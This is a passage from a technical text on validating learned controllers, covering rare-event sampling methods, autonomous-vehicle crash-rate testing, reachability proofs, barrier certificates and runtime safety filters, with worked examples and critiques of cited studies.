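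| Disruptions present | Probability in service | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | 12.5% | 7.76 |
| One | 2.94% | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| Two | 0.030% | 37.5% | 0.00079 |
| Three | 0.0001% | 12.5% | 0.000008 |

One test episode in eight now contains a violation. The tester can expect about 88 violations in 700 episodes, which gives an estimated violation probability of 88 × 0.000008 / 700, or about one in a million. The relative error is 10%, the same as for 100 million plain episodes.

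Raising the probability of each disruption to 90% would cut the number of episodes to 37. At 100%, a single episode would give the exact answer, but only because violations in this example need all three disruptions. If two were sometimes enough, sampling at 100% would never produce the violations with only two disruptions, and the estimate would be too low.

Testers seldom know in advance which disruptions to make more likely. Corso and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which learns this from the test episodes. It starts with a proposal close to the service probabilities, runs a batch of episodes and selects the worst, typically 1% to 20% of the batch. It then adjusts the proposal to make similar episodes more likely, and repeats the process until the worst episodes are violations.

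The search agent from adaptive stress testing can also supply a proposal. Lipkis and Agogino tried this on a simple runway problem for which a formula gives the exact failure probability, $4.02 \times 10^{-13}$. Ten million samples produced an estimate of $3.25 \times 10^{-13}$ with a standard error of $1.38 \times 10^{-13}$, which is within one standard error of the exact value. Plain simulation would need about 20 trillion episodes for the same precision.

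### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting keeps the disruptions at their service probabilities and divides the path to a violation into stages. With $\rho$ again the smallest safety margin in an episode, choose thresholds $r_1 > r_2 > \dots > r_K = 0$. Then, with $r_0$ infinite,

$$\mathbb{P}[\rho < 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{P}\big[\rho < r_k \mid \rho < r_{k-1}\big] .$$

For the store, the thresholds might be margins of 2.5, 1.8, 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If one episode in ten gets below 2.5, one in ten of those gets below 1.8, and so on, the probability of getting below 0 is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, and each factor of 0.1 is easy to estimate.

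Testers rarely know suitable thresholds beforehand, so they usually set them from the results. They run 1,000 episodes, keep the 100 whose smallest margins are lowest, and use the highest of those 100 margins as the threshold. They then copy these episodes to get back to 1,000 and make a series of small random changes to the disruptions in each copy. They accept a change only if the margin stays below the threshold, and they choose which changes to accept in a way that preserves the service probabilities. The worst 100 of the new set determine the next threshold. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) instead fixes the thresholds in advance, saves the simulator's state when an episode crosses one, and restarts from there with new random events.

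If the stages were independent, 5,400 episodes per stage, or 32,400 in total, would be enough for a 10% relative error. The copying procedure needs more because each small change means rerunning the episode. With ten changes per copy, the total is about 275,000 episodes, still 360 times fewer than plain simulation needs.

However, the stages are not independent. All the copies come from episodes that survived earlier stages, and they remain similar to those episodes after a few small changes. If the first 1,000 episodes include too few that approach the limit in the most dangerous way, every later stage will too. Setting thresholds from the same episodes adds to the dependence. In the example, each stage has a relative error of 4.1%. Six independent errors would combine to 10%, but if they all went in the same direction, they would add up to 24%. Testers should therefore repeat the whole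 procedure to measure the error. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) also notes that too few samples per stage can make the estimate substantially wrong.

The method depends on a measure that changes gradually as a violation approaches. In the example of the battery that needs time to recharge between outages, customers stay fully supplied until it runs out, so their supply margin does not indicate that a second outage is about to arrive too soon. The battery's remaining charge would be a better measure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) found that earlier automatic methods for choosing the measure were ineffective when a failure depends on unlikely timing, and developed an automatic method that accounts for how long each event has left to run.

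### Bayesian safety validation

When each run takes a lot of time or computing power, a tester can fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process, which predicts the chance of failure for every possible input and how uncertain each prediction is. Each round adds three runs: one where the model is most uncertain, one chosen to refine the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one sampled from the predicted failure region in proportion to how likely each input is in service.

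For a system that always gives the same result for the same input, the final estimate comes from the model. Moss and colleagues laid a 500-by-500 grid over two inputs, added up the service probability of the points where the model predicted failure, and divided that sum by the total for all points.

They tested the method on three mathematical problems with known answers. After 999 runs, the errors were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. Plain simulation with 252,500 runs produced no estimate at all on one of the three. They also showed why the method needs all three kinds of run, using a problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 runs:

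| How the runs were chosen | Share of runs that failed | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure region only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Choosing runs only from the predicted failure region produced the most failures, but a much worse estimate of the failure probability than exploration alone. A tester who judged methods by the number of failures they found would therefore choose a less accurate one.

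Moss and colleagues then applied the method to a neural network that locates the runway in camera images during landing. The inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. The method found 571 failures in 999 simulated images, compared with about six expected from plain sampling. The estimated failure probability was 0.58% and settled after just over 400 images. Plain sampling would need about 17,000 images for a relative error of 10%. Nobody knows the true probability, so the accuracy of the estimate is unconfirmed.

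The approach suits systems with only a few inputs. A grid of 500 values per input is already too large to evaluate with six inputs, and a controller that faces a new disruption at each of 100 steps has at least 100 inputs. The computing time for the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs.

### Proposals that depend on the state

For long episodes, the proposal can choose each disruption according to the current state of the system. The weight of an episode with $T$ steps is then

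$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)} .$$

Small differences between $p$ and $q$ compound in this product. A 5% difference at each of 200 steps can change the weight by a factor of 17,000, so the proposal has to change the disruptions only where doing so makes a violation more likely.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a neural network to do this. Their algorithm keeps a set of episodes and draws new ones from the proposal each round. A new episode is more likely to replace an old one if it is closer to failure and more probable in service relative to the proposal. The algorithm then retrains the network to produce episodes like those in the set. The final estimate uses the samples from all rounds.

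They compared methods on four simulated systems, with ten trials each and 50,000 episodes per trial. The last three columns give the average error as a percentage of the true probability.

| System | Steps | Failures per 100,000 episodes | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81 | 53 | 6 |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 100 | 5.9 | 28 | 22 | 9 |
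| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 | 54 | 26 | 18 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 | 74 | 113 | 9 |

On the last three systems, plain simulation would need roughly 20 to 30 times as many episodes to match the state-dependent proposal. The saving on the pendulum looks larger but is hard to measure. Delecki and colleagues estimated the true probability from 10 million plain episodes. These would contain about 200 pendulum failures, so the estimate would itself have a relative error of 7%. An error of 6% is too small to measure against that reference.

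Close agreement between trials does not guarantee an accurate estimate, as the cross-entropy result for the pendulum shows. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the learned proposal pushed it only one way. The estimates averaged 54% below the true probability, with a reported spread of only 5 percentage points. Plain simulation had a spread of 99 points, so anyone comparing the two methods by consistency would have wrongly chosen cross-entropy.

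### Automated vehicles in simulated traffic

The best-known use of importance sampling on a learned system is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which estimated crash rates by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous. A neural network sets the probability that the most critical nearby car makes an aggressive manoeuvre, while every other car drives as in recorded traffic. Dangerous moments are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a related task, finding situations that make the vehicle crash. "Dense" learning discards the moments without danger, which were 99.8% of all steps in the basic highway setting.

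The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, not counting the episodes used to train the traffic.

| Setting | Plain testing | Learned traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
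| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real car drove among simulated ones. At 90% confidence, the stated precision requires at least 25 crashes with simulated cars in the 156 highway tests. That many crashes is enough if their weights are similar, but so few tests could easily miss a rare crash with a large weight.

Feng and colleagues also tried training the network on data from its own changing behaviour. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the true crash rate.

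Members of the same group have since built the technique into a proposed third-party safety assessment. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets the critical car's behaviour as a weighted average of natural driving and dangerous manoeuvres, so natural driving always remains part of the test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, pair this crash-rate test with a separate test of basic driving skills. They cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

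That finding also matters for the crash-rate test. In the two-lane highway experiment, the average crash had a weight of about 0.00005, but a crash in entirely natural traffic has a weight of 1. One such crash among 91,000 episodes would raise the estimate about 70-fold. If these crashes are too rare to appear in the test, the estimate leaves them out.

The skills test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) covers familiar situations, such as another car cutting in, but it doesn't measure how often the vehicle collides. Each case runs three times, and the vehicle fails the case if it collides in any run. A vehicle that collides in 20% of runs of a case would still pass it about half the time.

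### Precise estimates that are wrong

An importance-sampling estimate can depend on a handful of episodes. Return to the three disruptions and suppose that the 700 episodes contain the expected 88 violations with all three, plus one violation with only two. That one has a weight of 0.00079, more than the other 88 combined, and raises the estimate from 1.0 to 2.1 in a million. The effective sample size shows the problem:

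$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} ,$$

where the sums run over the violations. If all the weights are equal, it is simply the number of violations. Here it is 3.5, so the 89 violations are worth three or four equally weighted ones, and the relative error is over 50%. In the two-lane highway experiment, 91,000 tests would contain about 290 crashes, but the precision reached corresponds to only about 30 of equal weight.

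A high effective sample size doesn't rule out kinds of violation that never appeared in the test. Suppose the controller also violates its limit whenever a certain sensor freezes, which happens in five episodes in a million, independently of the other disruptions. The true violation probability is then six in a million. The tester doesn't know about this weakness and leaves the sensor at its normal failure rate. The chance that it freezes in any of the 700 episodes is 0.35%, so the test will almost certainly give an estimate of about one in a million, with a relative error of 10% and an effective sample size of 88.

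Repeating the test doesn't help much either, because there is a 97% chance that ten independent repeats would all miss the frozen sensor. Repeats do reveal unstable weights and correlated stages. The estimate is still mathematically unbiased, because the rare tests that include a frozen sensor can give far too high a figure. A violation with a frozen sensor and no other disruption has a weight of 7.76 and raises the estimate to about 1.1%.

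A mixed proposal solves the problem once the tester suspects the sensor. Half the episodes raise the probability of each of the three original disruptions to 50%, and the other half freeze the sensor with 50% probability. Calculating the weights from the two halves combined gives violations with all three disruptions a weight of 0.000016 and those with a frozen sensor a weight of 0.00002. About 220 episodes are then enough to estimate the total violation probability to within 10%. Failures found by falsification and combination tests are the best guide to what the mixture should include.

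To guard against causes that nobody suspects, the tester can run a share of the episodes at service probabilities. If the share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much a surprising violation can distort the estimate. But 70 ordinary episodes have almost no chance of finding the frozen sensor. The cap also depends on whether the distributions are mixed once per episode or at every time step. Lipkis and Agogino mix them at every time step, so the caps multiply. With equal shares, the weight of a 20-step episode could reach about a million.

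The estimate also depends on the shape of the proposal distribution. In an example with three failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that a proposal concentrated around known failures missed the third region and gave a biased estimate, while a heavy-tailed proposal, which samples distant values more often, reached it.

Ordinary testing is still necessary, whichever proposal is used. About 88 of the 700 episodes have no disruption. If none of them contains a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate without disruptions is 3.3%. The estimate of one in a million is therefore valid only if the controller is safe without disruptions, and showing that to the same standard takes 3 million episodes without disruptions.

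### Sensitivity to the disruption model

Every weight contains the assumed probability of the disruptions in service, so an error there carries straight into the estimate. Testers can check this without running new episodes by recalculating the weights. For the 700 episodes above, with violations only when all three disruptions occur:

| Assumption about the disruptions | Weight of each violation | Estimate per million episodes |
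|---|---|---|
| 0.5% each, independent | 0.000001 | 0.125 |
| 1% each, independent | 0.000008 | 1 |
| 2% each, independent | 0.000064 | 8 |
| 1% each, plus the storm described earlier | 0.001 | 126 |

The relative sampling error is 10% in every row, although the estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. Moss and colleagues likewise note that the runway detector's estimated failure probability depends largely on the assumed distribution of approaches. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the traffic simulator used in the 2025 vehicle assessment, notes that crash-rate estimates are accurate only if the simulated traffic represents real driving.

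The assumed frequencies usually come from limited records. If an episode is one day and the tester saw each disruption ten times in 1,000 days, each frequency has a relative error of about 32%. The product of the three frequencies has an error of about 55%, which more simulation can't reduce. Reducing it to 10% would take about 300 occurrences of each disruption, or 82 years of daily records. With records that long, the tester could also check whether the disruptions are independent. All three should occur on the same day about four times with the storm, but almost certainly never if they are independent.

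## Proofs and runtime safety filters

Sampling can estimate or bound the probability of a violation, but it can't show that the probability is zero. A proof can show this for a mathematical model of the system, because it covers every starting state and every sequence of disturbances within stated bounds, including sequences too rare for any test to produce. A safety filter applies similar reasoning while the controller runs, and replaces any proposed action that fails its check.

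### A proof for the store

Take the store's controller from the load tests, which corrects by a quarter of the distance between the level and 5, up to 1.0. Let the total disturbance $w$ take any value from −1.0 to 1.0 at each step, in the worst possible order. To prove that the level stays between 0 and 10, it is enough to check one step from every level:

- **From 9 to 10,** the controller applies its full correction, so the next level is $x + w - 1.0$. Since $w$ is at most 1.0, this is no higher than $x$, and it can't be lower than 7.
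- **From 1 to 9,** the correction is $(x-5)/4$, so the next level is $0.75x + 1.25 + w$. This always lies between 1 and 9.
- **From 0 to 1,** the argument is the mirror image of the first case, and the next level lies between 0 and 3.

Every level in the permitted range therefore leads to another level in that range. The same argument applies at every later step, so the level never leaves the range. Engineers call such a range invariant.

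If the disturbance can reach 1.2, the first case fails. The next level can be $x + 1.2 - 1.0 = x + 0.2$, so a level of 10 can rise to 10.2. A narrower range doesn't help, because its highest level also rises by 0.2 under full correction. So no controller can be safe against a disturbance of 1.2 that lasts indefinitely. A proof could still cover a shorter disturbance. If the level starts at 8 or below and the controller applies full correction at once, it can withstand two blocked outlets for ten steps.

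The falsification search found a violation with a push of 0.8, well inside the proof's bound. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof assumes that the controller receives the true level, and the sensor in that run read 2 too low. At a true level of 10, the controller would have received a reading of 8 and applied a correction of 0.75, less than the push. For pushes of up to 1.0, the proof still works with sensor errors of up to 1, since a reading of 9 already triggers full correction.

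### Propagating sets of states

Three cases were enough for the store because its controller is a simple formula. A neural network with hundreds of neurons has too many cases to check by hand. Reachability analysis instead computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after each step. It starts with a box of possible initial states, bounds the network's outputs over that box, uses the system model to bound the next states, and repeats the process from those states.

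The computed set is usually an over-approximation, meaning that it also contains states the system can't reach. If the set stays inside the limits throughout the period analyzed, the analysis proves safety for that period. If it crosses a limit, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach the states past the limit.

The error can grow quickly. Suppose the store starts between 4 and 6 with no disturbance. The simplest method treats the level and the correction as unrelated, so it combines the highest level with the lowest correction, which the controller never does.

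| Step | True range of levels | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 to 6.00 | 4.00 to 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.25 to 5.75 | 3.75 to 6.25 |
| 4 | 4.68 to 5.32 | 2.56 to 7.44 |
| 8 | 4.90 to 5.10 | −0.77 to 10.77 |

By the eighth step, the method can no longer rule out a violation, even though the true level has almost settled at 5. Better tools track how the correction depends on the level, or split the starting box into smaller boxes and analyse each separately.

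Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round of a yearly competition in which four such tools worked on 12 benchmark problems. The problems give a rough idea of the system sizes that specialists now attempt. Three of them are:

| Problem | State variables | Controller | Starting box | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another that brakes | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Positions within 20 m and 1 m, speeds within 0.2 m/s | 5 s, 50 decisions |
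| Cart steadied by a rotating arm | 4 | 3 hidden layers | 0.1 wide in each variable | 20 s, 20 decisions |
| Car steering to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 neurons | 0.05 wide in position, 0.01 in angle and speed | 10 s, 50 decisions |

These starting boxes are tiny compared with the region the cart has to stay within. That region is 4 units wide in each of the cart's four variables, so filling it would take $40^4$, or 2.56 million, boxes of this size. The times are also short.

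One of the four tools, immrax, also analyses a controller that acts continuously, while the benchmark controllers act at fixed intervals. A proof about the continuous controller doesn't automatically cover the real one, because the system keeps moving between the real controller's decisions.

Older reachability methods divide the state space into a grid. In *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), So and Fan put the practical limit of these methods at about five continuous variables. With 100 values per variable, five variables need 10 billion grid points, and the 17 variables in their F-16 example would need $10^{34}$. So and Fan demonstrated their F-16 controller only in simulation. The transmission network in Pan and colleagues' experiment has 54 generators and 186 lines, so a detailed proof covering all of it is a long way off.

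### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids computing a new set at every step. It is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions:

1. $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state.
2. $B(x) > 0$ for every state past a limit.
3. If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(x') \le 0$ for every next state $x'$ that an allowed disturbance can produce.

Together, these conditions mean that the system starts on the safe side of the barrier and can never cross it. For the store, $B(x) = |x-5| - 5$ works. It is at most −2 for starting levels between 2 and 8 and positive outside the limits, and the third condition follows from the three cases above. The certificate holds for any length of time, and no error accumulates.

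Finding $B$ is the hard part. According to So and Fan, engineers can seldom construct one by hand for a general nonlinear system, and the main optimisation methods work only when polynomials describe the system's motion. Developers can also train a second neural network to act as $B$. Someone then has to prove that the third condition holds at every state, because a test of even a million sampled states could miss a violation.

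### Certificates that allow some violations

Some disturbances have no firm upper bound. The scenario approach, a standard method in control engineering, uses random samples instead. The engineer draws $N$ scenarios and computes the best design that works in all of them. If the design problem is convex and has $n$ adjustable numbers, the chance of choosing a design that fails in more than a share $\varepsilon$ of future scenarios is at most

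$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^{\,i}\,(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With one adjustable number, this reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the formula for a test run with no failures. 59 scenarios then give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With five adjustable numbers, the same confidence requires 181 scenarios, because a more flexible design can fit the sampled scenarios more closely.

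A scenario certificate and a worst-case proof can give different guarantees for the same controller. Suppose two of the store's outlets block in 1% of episodes. The proof for disturbances up to 1.0 rules out violations in the other 99% but doesn't cover the 1%. A scenario certificate with a 5% tolerance covers all episodes, but it could hold even if the controller failed every time two outlets blocked.

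Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, certify controllers when the system's transition probabilities must be learned from samples. They require that the probability of an episode's total cost exceeding its budget, with later costs counting for less, stay at or below a stated limit. The algorithm samples the same number of next states for every state-action pair. It then works backwards from the end of the episode, tracking the remaining budget, to compute the probability that the budget runs out. At each step it assumes the worst transition probabilities still compatible with the samples. If no controller passes, it returns "UNRESOLVED".

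This caution takes a lot of data. For example, a system might have 1,000 combinations of state and action, each with two possible next states, one of which would use up the budget. Even if that bad state never appears in 1,000 samples of each combination, Lu and Yi's formula still allows it a probability of 1.7% per step at 95% confidence, which compounds to 81% over 100 steps. Reducing the 100-step probability to 5% takes about 40,000 samples of each combination, or 40 million in all. Direct testing would need only 59 clean episodes to support the same 5% for one finished controller. However, Lu and Yi's certificate holds for every controller in the class at once, so a developer can choose among them after seeing the data without correcting for that choice.

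The method also requires a finite number of states and the ability to sample any of them at will. Such sampling is easy in a simulator, but no operator would overload a real line thousands of times to collect the samples.

### A "zero constraint violation" theorem

The theorem by Li and colleagues guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, only that the *expected* cost of each policy used during learning stays within a threshold, so individual runs can still exceed it.

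The learner begins with a policy already known to be safe. Call its expected cost $\gamma$ and the threshold $\tau$, and let $U$ be a cautious upper estimate of the learned policy's expected cost. At the start of each episode, the algorithm chooses one of the two policies at random and keeps it until the end. When $U$ is above $\tau$, it chooses the safe policy with probability

$$\psi = \frac{U-\tau}{U-\gamma} .$$

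If $\gamma$ is 2, $\tau$ is 5 and $U$ is 20, then $\psi$ is 15/18, or 5/6, and the expected cost of the mixture is at most $\tfrac{5}{6}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 20 = 5$. The mixture may therefore run a policy whose average cost is four times the threshold in one episode out of six and still meet the theorem's definition of zero violation.

In the first episode, the learner has no information about costs except their maximum. If an episode has 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, $U$ is 100, and the learner has a 3% chance of taking completely random actions for the whole episode.

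The threshold also has to be above zero, because the theorem requires the safe policy's cost, which can't be negative, to be strictly below it. If each violating step has a cost of 1, requiring that no violation ever occurs would mean a threshold of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover that requirement. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same from one episode to the next, so it doesn't cover a worn pump or a new kind of outage.

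In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao and Borrelli (2025) aim for safety in individual runs instead. They start from a certified backup controller and accept only changes to the network's parameters that preserve safety, so each version is safe if the last one was. This depends on knowing how sharply the safety measures can change with the parameters. They estimate that from the steepest change seen so far, which they acknowledge is optimistic, and raise the estimate whenever it proves too low. They also evaluate safety on a finite set of test runs, because checking every starting state is infeasible. A controller could therefore meet all their conditions and still violate a limit from a starting state they didn't test.

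### How a filter chooses an action

Each time the controller proposes an action, a filter reads the current state, predicts where the action would lead and checks the prediction. The main kinds of filter differ in how they do this check.

A shield from model checking uses a finite model of the system. Before deployment, the designer's software discards every state past a limit. It then discards every state from which some disturbance could force the system into a discarded one, whatever the controller does, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in the remaining states. For the store, with disturbances up to 1.0 and ignoring rounding, every level from 0 to 10 remains. Near the upper limit, the shield requires

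$$x + 1.0 - u \le 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \ge x - 9 .$$

At a level of 9.5, the shield would raise a proposed correction from 0.2 to 0.5. If disturbances can reach 1.2, the first round discards levels above 9.8, the second discards those above 9.6, and eventually no levels are left, so the designer knows before deployment that no shield can work.

A control barrier function limits how fast the safety margin can shrink. With $h(x)$ for the margin, here $10 - x$, the filter picks the action closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies

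$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$$

for every allowed disturbance, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. For the store this means $u \ge 1.0 - \alpha(10-x)$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the filter requires a correction of at least 0.5 at level 8, where the shield would still permit none at all. It steps in earlier and more gradually. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the shield's rule.

Before allowing a proposed action, a predictive filter looks for a backup plan, which is a series of further actions that would keep the system within its limits and end in a state that a simple controller can hold safely. If the filter finds a plan, it lets the action through and stores the plan. If it doesn't, it carries out the plan it stored at the previous step, so a safe action is always available as long as its model of the system is right. However, the filter has to solve a planning problem between one decision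 and the next. This takes a lot of computation, according to So and Fan, who also note that guaranteeing a plan at every step is difficult for nonlinear systems.

When equipment responds slowly, a filter has to check several steps ahead. Suppose that the store's valve can change the correction by at most 0.2 a step, and that one blocked outlet at 120% load raises the level by 0.8 a step. At a level of 9 with the valve closed, a filter that checks only one step ahead would approve leaving it closed, because the next level is 9.8. But even if the valve starts opening at 9, as fast as it can, the level rises to 9.6, 10.0 and then 10.2, which is over the limit of 10. To stay within the limit, the valve has to start opening at 8.8 or below.

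### What can disable a filter

A filter needs an accurate enough model, up-to-date measurements and a safe action to switch to. A storm on a power grid can remove all three by bringing down a line that the filter's model still includes, interrupting the measurements that would reveal the change, and leaving the remaining generators with no spare output.

Measurement errors can affect a filter more than the controller behind it. The store's controller stays safe with a sensor error of up to 1, but the shield permits the smallest safe correction, which leaves no margin for sensor error. If the true level is 10 and the sensor reads 9.5, the shield permits a correction of 0.5 and the level can rise to 10.5. The designer can fix this by adding the largest expected sensor error to every reading, but no similar fix exists for two blocked outlets.

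A filter's check can also miss an unsafe combination. *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy* (Ibrahim and Nordin, 2026) tests a filter for a simulated wireless network in which up to four of 30 devices transmit at once. The filter looks up which pairs of devices interfere and removes devices until no such pair is left, but interference from several devices adds up. By the paper's formula, when signals are equally strong and there is little background noise, each signal has a signal-to-interference ratio of about 1 if two devices transmit and about 1/3 if four do. If reception needs a ratio of 0.5, every pair passes the check but the group of four fails to communicate. The experiment also appears to judge safety by pairs, so it could not have revealed this problem.

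At all four traffic loads, the filter corrected the controller in roughly 900 to 1,000 of every 1,000 time slots. A second rule restricted transmission to a single device whenever the controller had needed too many corrections. This rule applied to all but about one decision in 1,000. The absence of unsafe transmissions is therefore evidence about the filter and almost none about the learned controller. With the second rule, the network delivered about 1,000 packets per episode, compared with 2,300 to 2,700 for a version with only the pairwise check, although both versions sent only transmissions that had passed that check.

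### A power-grid filter that looks one step ahead

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (April 2026) claims that a grid filter enforces safety at runtime regardless of how good the learned controller is. The filter simulates each proposed action one step ahead and vetoes it if any line would exceed its rating. Malik combined it with an ordinary learned controller and with a two-level one, in which a high-level policy proposes changes to the network and a lower level carries them out. Episodes last up to 200 steps and end early if the grid collapses. Peak loading is the highest load on any line as a share of that line's rating, averaged over episodes.

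| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, 30 episodes | Ordinary, no filter | 164.3 | 0.92 | none possible |
| | Ordinary, with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | not reported |
| One line outage, 20 episodes | Ordinary, no filter | 50.4 | 1.21 | none possible |
| | Ordinary, with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-level, with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
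| Larger grid, no retraining | Ordinary, no filter | 200 | 0.88 | none possible |
| | Filter only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-level, no filter | 200 | 0.98 | none possible |
| | Two-level, with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The fourth row contradicts the claim that the filter enforces the line ratings whatever the controller does. If it did, peak loading could never exceed 1, but after an outage it averaged 1.14. The average survival time also implies that at least five of those 20 episodes ended early. Under normal conditions, at least two of the 30 episodes with the filter also ended early. The filter still helped a great deal, since the same controller without it lasted only 50 steps after an outage.

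The filter's design can let overloads through. A one-step check can approve an action that leads to an overload several steps later, as with the store's slow valve, and Malik lists delayed overloads as a subject for future work. The filter may also have no safe action to substitute. According to the paper's appendix, it replaces a vetoed action with doing nothing, which may itself leave a line overloaded, although elsewhere the paper describes a search for the nearest safe action. The only actions available in the appendix are doing nothing and disconnecting one line, so the controller can't relieve an overload by changing generation. The veto threshold is 1.0 in the main text but 0.98 in the appendix.

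The two-level controller did much better, but the filter rarely intervened, averaging 0.25 vetoes per episode, or five in 4,000 steps. Malik doesn't report the same outage test without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. All 20 episodes ran to the end, which gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on the probability of an early end after a single outage. Malik reports only the average peak, so there is no comparable bound for overloads. An average of 0.85 could include one episode that reached 1.2 if the others averaged 0.83.

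The test on the larger grid also provides little evidence for the filter. Every controller lasted all 200 steps, and the ordinary controller without a filter had almost the same peak loading as the full system. The paper gives no episode count for this comparison, and its default is five. Five episodes without a failure would leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. In a transfer test on another unfamiliar grid, the full system averaged 190.2 steps over 20 episodes, so at least one ended early.

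Malik's filter predicts with the same simulator that runs the test, so its model is better than any it could have on a real grid. Malik acknowledges that a real system would need a fast approximation. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, which is another reason to wait for independent replication before relying on the numbers.

### Testing the controller and the filter

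A low violation rate for the complete system can come from a good controller, a good filter or easy conditions. Testers can separate these by running the same starting states and disruptions in several ways:

| Run | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Controller without the filter, in simulation | How often the system depends on the filter |
| Filter with random or deliberately harmful actions | Whether the filter can keep the limits by itself |
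| Controller and filter together | The violation rate of the complete system |
| Both together, with a fault in the filter | What happens when the filter's model, sensors or timing are wrong |
| Both together, with no safe action available | How far and for how long the limits are broken |

The second run directly tests a claim like Malik's. Proposing random actions is a mild version of this test. A much harder version uses a search agent to choose both the proposed actions and the disruptions. If the agent finds a violation within the filter's stated assumptions, the claim is false.

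With matched scenarios, the tester can count the violations that the filter prevented and those that it caused, as when the fixed rules in the diabetes study pushed glucose too low. The tester should also record the intervention rate at each load level. If the rate climbs steeply towards the edge of the operating domain, the controller is relying more on the filter where the filter has the fewest safe actions left.

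Filter faults need their own tests because they can share a cause with the controller's mistakes. If the controller alone would violate a limit in 1% of episodes and the filter independently fails in 1%, the two coincide in one episode in 10,000. But if a frozen sensor causes half of the controller's violations and also disables the filter, they coincide in at least 0.5% of episodes, 50 times as often. Useful faults to inject include a frozen or late measurement, a line outage missing from the filter's model, a pump weaker than the model assumes, and a calculation that doesn't finish in time. The tester should combine each of these with the disruptions that make the filter necessary.

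For the last run, a reference solver can identify scenarios in which every action leads to a violation. The tester should report these separately and check what the filter does in them, because some responses are much better than others. If two of the store's outlets block when the level is at 5, a filter that does nothing as its fallback lets the level pass 10 on the fifth step. A filter that applies full correction instead keeps the level within the limit for 25 steps, which may be long enough for an operator to clear an outlet.

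## Evidence from real operation and the case for acceptance

Simulated tests and proofs depend on a model of the equipment, and only operation of the real equipment fully checks that model. Because a controller with an undiscovered weakness could damage the plant, operators gather field evidence in stages and give the controller more authority at each one. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, describes a typical path. Developers start in simulation and then connect the controller to real hardware on a test bench. Next they log its decisions in a working data centre without acting on them, and finally they let it control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

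### Replay, shadow operation and limited authority

In replay, engineers feed recorded sensor readings to the controller and compare its decisions with the old controller's. Replay is fast and harmless, and it can include every disturbance on record. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) replayed 60 days of hotel air-conditioning records in two and a half days.

However, the recorded readings are the results of the old controller's actions, so replay can't show the effect of an action that controller never took. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained on less than a year of logs from a rule-based controller that kept many of its settings constant. The models predicted the recorded outcomes well, but their predictions often didn't depend on the actions at all.

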